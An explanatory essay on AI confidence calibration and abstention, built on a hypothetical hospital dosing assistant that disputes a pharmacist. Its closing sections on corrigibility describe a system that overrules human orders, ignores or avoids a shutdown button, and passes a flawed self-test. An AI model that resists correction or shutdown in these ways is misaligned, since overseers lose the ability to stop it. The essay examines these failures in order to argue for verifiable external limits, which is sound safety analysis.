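A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 9 gives 90%, and a penalty of 99 gives 99%. Such a rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

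If a dosing assistant gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, trusting its stated 95% confidence leads it to expect a gain of half a point per answer. At its actual 70% accuracy, it loses 2 points on average. Its overconfidence makes no difference if the penalty is below about 2.3, because 70% accuracy is then enough to justify answering, or above 19, because even 95% isn't enough.

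### The dispute with the pharmacist

The dose example so far has left out the pharmacist's record. Suppose her doses are right 80% of the time, her errors are independent of the assistant's, and two wrong doses always differ. Write a for the assistant's chance of being right and u for hers. They agree only when both are right, so they disagree with probability 1 − au, and

P(assistant right | they disagree) = a(1 − u) / (1 − au)

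The result depends heavily on which figure the assistant uses for itself (percentages rounded):

| Self-estimate | Assistant right | Pharmacist right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its stated 95% | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Its record of 70% | 32% | 55% | 14% |

Under these assumptions, the assistant should favour its own dose if a is greater than u. The pharmacist's 80% lies between 70% and 95%, so which dose the assistant prefers depends only on its self-estimate.

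Out of 1,000 doses, the two would disagree about 440. The assistant would be right in 140 of those cases, the pharmacist in 240 and neither in 60, so an assistant that always insisted on its own dose would get 100 fewer right than one that always deferred. If the assistant were really right 95% of the time, it would expect only 240 disagreements. It could notice the extra 200 without knowing the correct doses, and they are a sign that something is wrong. But they don't show whose accuracy is lower than assumed, because an assistant that was right 95% of the time would also have 440 disagreements with a pharmacist who was right only 59% of the time.

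Suppose the assistant and the pharmacist make the same mistake on 150 of the 1,000 doses, and otherwise never err together. They now disagree on only 200 doses, and the pharmacist is right on 150 of those, or 75%. Shared mistakes strengthen the assistant's reason to defer in a dispute, but disputes would not reveal the 150 doses that both got wrong. A hospital that kept a log of past disputes could skip these assumptions and count how often each had been right.

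### Belief and action

Preferring one dose to another doesn't settle whether to give it. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, and neither dose in the dispute reaches it, even if the assistant trusts its own 95%. Suppose also that someone can look up the correct dose with certainty, at a cost of 0.2 points in time and trouble. The expected scores are then:

| Action | If the assistant uses 95% | If it uses 70% |
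|---|---|---|
| Give its own dose | −1.1 | −5.8 |
| Give the pharmacist's dose | −7.3 | −3.5 |
| Give no dose | 0 | 0 |
| Look up the dose first | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two self-estimates lead to opposite beliefs about who is right, but to the same action. A cheap check has this advantage even without a dispute. Giving a dose unchecked beats looking it up only if

p > 1 − c / (1 + λ)

where c is the cost of the check. With a cost of 0.2 and a penalty of 9, the dose would have to be at least 98% likely to be right, so the assistant should ask for a check whether it believes 95% or 70%. If the check cost more than 0.5, an assistant that believed 95% would wrongly skip it.

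Assigning a value of zero to giving no dose leaves out the harm of waiting. In an emergency where withholding treatment is as harmful as giving the wrong dose, and nobody has time to look anything up, the best choice is the dose more likely to be right. That choice again depends on the self-estimate, so an error in it can harm the patient.

Besides asserting its dose or staying silent, the assistant can show the pharmacist its figure and its working, tell her that it is right about 70% of the time on such doses, and say that it now thinks her dose is more likely to be right. She can then check the step where they differ. Agolli recommends this kind of check when an agent's conclusion conflicts with its self-assessment. The patient should not receive either dose until one of them has found the mistake.

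### Whether models act on their confidence

A better self-estimate is of little use to a model if the estimate doesn't affect its choices. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does.

Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option for abstaining, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its token probabilities from when it had to answer predicted which ones. Confidence affected abstention about ten times as strongly as the difficulty or topic of the question did. When told to abstain unless its confidence exceeded a given percentage, the model abstained more as that percentage rose. The researchers also made Gemma 3 27B abstain more or less often by changing its activations.

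In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. The prompt offered one point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and nothing for "ABSTAIN". Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 raised the confidence needed to justify an answer from 9% to 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made hardly any difference.

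The two findings are partly compatible because the tests measured different things. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. A model that always used that threshold would abstain on the questions it was least sure of, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but it would not show the change Wang and colleagues looked for, which was abstaining more when the penalty for mistakes rose.

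That doesn't explain why GPT-4o responded when the researchers changed the threshold, though the prompts probably explain some of it. GPT-4o's prompt stated the threshold as a percentage and instructed the model to rate its confidence, then compare the two. Wang and colleagues asked for "your best answer" and stated only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues also selected for abstention to some extent. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. When Gemma hardly reacted to the thresholds, they tried 20 rewordings and kept one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

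Even GPT-4o followed the thresholds loosely. When the stated threshold was only 46%, it abstained half the time even though it was 80% confident. The two studies suggest that models can use confidence to decide when to answer, but often don't unless the prompt lays out the procedure.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a similar failure in six models from 2024. In one test, a right answer scored nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers presented the same choice as a bare gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently reason about the odds, but mostly didn't while also answering a question. Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence estimate and the decision to answer or refuse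 raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05 when a wrong answer lost 8 points. Listing the same steps in a single prompt brought no consistent improvement.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold, because a single model could then be the best at every threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this idea on 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have increased. In eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, abstention rose by at most 4.8 points.

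Moon's result suggests that how a prompt offers abstention can matter far more than the threshold it states, which fits the difference between the two earlier studies. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o responded to thresholds and the small models didn't, though size may be part of the reason. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai's team abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than if they had never answered.

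A hospital can have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated what this would have achieved on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers. On a scale where always being wrong scores about −1 and never answering scores 0, GPT-5-mini's average would have improved from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models would have improved, but all would still have scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high, which the software does not correct.

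Moon therefore used known answers to correct each model's confidence before applying the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this beat the "I abstain" instruction for all 12 versions, mainly because the models answered more questions. But when Moon took the correction from one collection of factual questions and applied it to another, the result at a threshold of 75% was worse than never answering.

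Developers can also apply the penalty during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models largely failed to adjust to penalties stated in the prompt, but that training with different penalties produced models with different degrees of caution. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty. A hospital might therefore need one version of the assistant for routine tablets and a more cautious one for infusions.

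These experiments are mostly about whether to answer. An agent must also decide when to verify a step, go back or abandon an approach, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence controls those decisions in the same way.

### Yielding too readily

A model can also respond too strongly to disagreement. Chat models in 2023 often dropped an answer when a user merely asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell on average. In the more recent experiment with invented advisers, Gemma 3 12B lost far more confidence than the contrary advice justified. Such an assistant would rightly yield to the pharmacist, but also to a patient with a mistaken hunch.

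Yielding improves accuracy only if the assistant gives up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Let f_w be the share of its wrong answers that it gives up, f_r the share of its right ones, and g the chance that the replacement for a wrong answer is right. Accuracy rises if

f_w / f_r > a / ((1 − a) × g)

The more accurate an assistant is, the more selective it must be about giving up its answers. If half of its replacements for wrong answers are right, an assistant that is right 70% of the time must be nearly five times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering its accuracy. An assistant that is right 95% of the time must be 38 times as likely.

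A good critic can help select which answers to change. The pharmacist disputes all 300 of the assistant's wrong doses but only 140 of its 700 right ones, and her own dose is right in 240 of the 300 cases. If the assistant adopted her dose whenever she disputed its own, it would have 800 right doses instead of 700. A patient whose guesses are right 20% of the time would also dispute all 300 wrong doses, but would dispute 560 of the right ones too. Adopting the patient's dose in every dispute would leave only 200 right doses.

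A user's "Are you sure?" is not evidence that an answer is wrong if the user asks it equally often after right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that 70% of an assistant's doses are right, and a pharmacist asks the question after 60% of the wrong doses and 20% of the right ones. A questioned dose then has a 44% chance of being right. That is a strong reason to recheck the dose, but the assistant can't tell from the question what the right dose might be.

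The models themselves seem only modestly selective about which answers they withdraw. In Kumaran's study of commitment, the four models that answered without reasoning withdrew wrong answers only 3 to 22 percentage points more often than right ones. These figures are only a rough guide to how such models would handle a dispute, because withdrawing an answer differs from yielding to a critic.

### A system that sees no reason to defer

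Some researchers worry more about a system that won't yield when it should, especially when people want to correct it or switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the usual definition of a corrigible system, one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite any incentive to resist. The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models when a system would have its own reasons to cooperate. According to Carey's summary in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a system that is unsure what people value has an incentive to follow a shutdown order if the order gives it information about which actions are good.

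Suppose a system has a plan that is worth 1 if it is good and −9 if it is bad, while switching off is worth 0. The system thinks the plan is 95% likely to be good, so it expects 0.5 from going ahead. If it lets a person decide, and that person always recognises a bad plan, it expects 0.95. The extra 0.45 comes entirely from its 5% doubt, so a system that was certain of its plan would have no incentive to ask.

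If the person also makes mistakes, misjudging one plan in five, the system expects to do better by deferring only if it thinks its plan is less than about 97% likely to be good. If it put the chance at 99%, it would overrule the person, which is the correct choice given that estimate. But if such plans were really good only 70% of the time, overruling would lose 2 points on average, while deferring would roughly break even.

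Carey builds a game in which the human can do nothing about this kind of mistake. A hidden fact has two equally likely values. A risky plan is worth 2 to the human under one value and −50 under the other, and a safe plan is worth 1 under both. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's goal, so that it calculates 54 instead of −50. A system with this error prefers the risky plan whatever the hidden fact is, so nothing the human orders or reveals can change its choice. The system correctly accounts for its uncertainty about the hidden fact, but not for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

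The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other 95% can't raise it by more than 1.9, so the human loses points on average. A shutdown button changes nothing if the system decides whether to obey it, because the system expects to gain by continuing. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe plan and switch off any system that starts on the risky one. The human then scores 1 point in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

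A faulty system can defeat even a hard-coded shutdown button by avoiding the situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a sound system would also switch itself off. Designers could instead compensate the system for whatever it expected to lose by shutting down. That works if avoiding the button leaves the system worse off, but fails if avoidance brings even a slight benefit.

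Carey also considers a self-test that other researchers had proposed. The system begins by following orders, checks how well its model predicts them, and defers permanently if it predicts badly. But a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one would treat both as the same action, so its predictions would always match its orders. It would pass the test and then choose the bad action every time. A dosing assistant that graded its past doses by a wrong rule would also pass its own review.

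These games show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. They also describe systems that calculate expected reward from an explicit goal, and language models don't obviously work like that. But the argument about self-estimates doesn't need that assumption. If an assistant defers only because it thinks it may be wrong, its reason to defer is weakest when it most underestimates its errors.

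### Limits that don't depend on the self-estimate

Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't rely on the whole system being free of serious errors. He proposes a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

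A hospital can apply the same idea on a small scale. Software outside the model could hold back every disputed dose until someone has looked it up, regardless of the assistant's reported confidence, so an increase from 95% to 99% would not release the dose any sooner.

The obvious objection is that such limits sacrifice good outcomes when the system is right. The assistant is right about 140 of the 440 disputed doses, and the limit delays those too. This problem grows as the assistant improves. If it were right 99% of the time, it would be right in about 95% of its disputes with the pharmacist, and few of the delays would prevent an error by the assistant.

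Making an exception to the limit when the assistant is very confident would also let through doses about which it was very confident and wrong. With a penalty of 9, releasing such doses unchecked does better than withholding them only if more than 90% of them are right, and the threshold is higher if they can be checked with little effort. The assistant's confidence can't establish that enough of them are right, because an assistant with a wrong dosing rule could be just as confident. If a long record of disputed doses showed that enough were right, the hospital could relax the limit, because that evidence wouldn't depend on the assistant's estimate of its own reliability.

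This reply is less convincing for rare events such as an emergency shutdown, where no useful record may exist. The case for a fixed limit then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In Carey's game, the loss is a point or two when a sound system obeys a needless shutdown order, but can be 50 when a faulty system ignores a necessary one. The harms could weigh against a fixed limit if stopping were itself dangerous, as it would be for a system controlling an infusion that a patient can't do without. Before imposing the limit, the designers would have to give the system a safe way to stop, such as having the pump hold its last approved rate until a nurse arrives.
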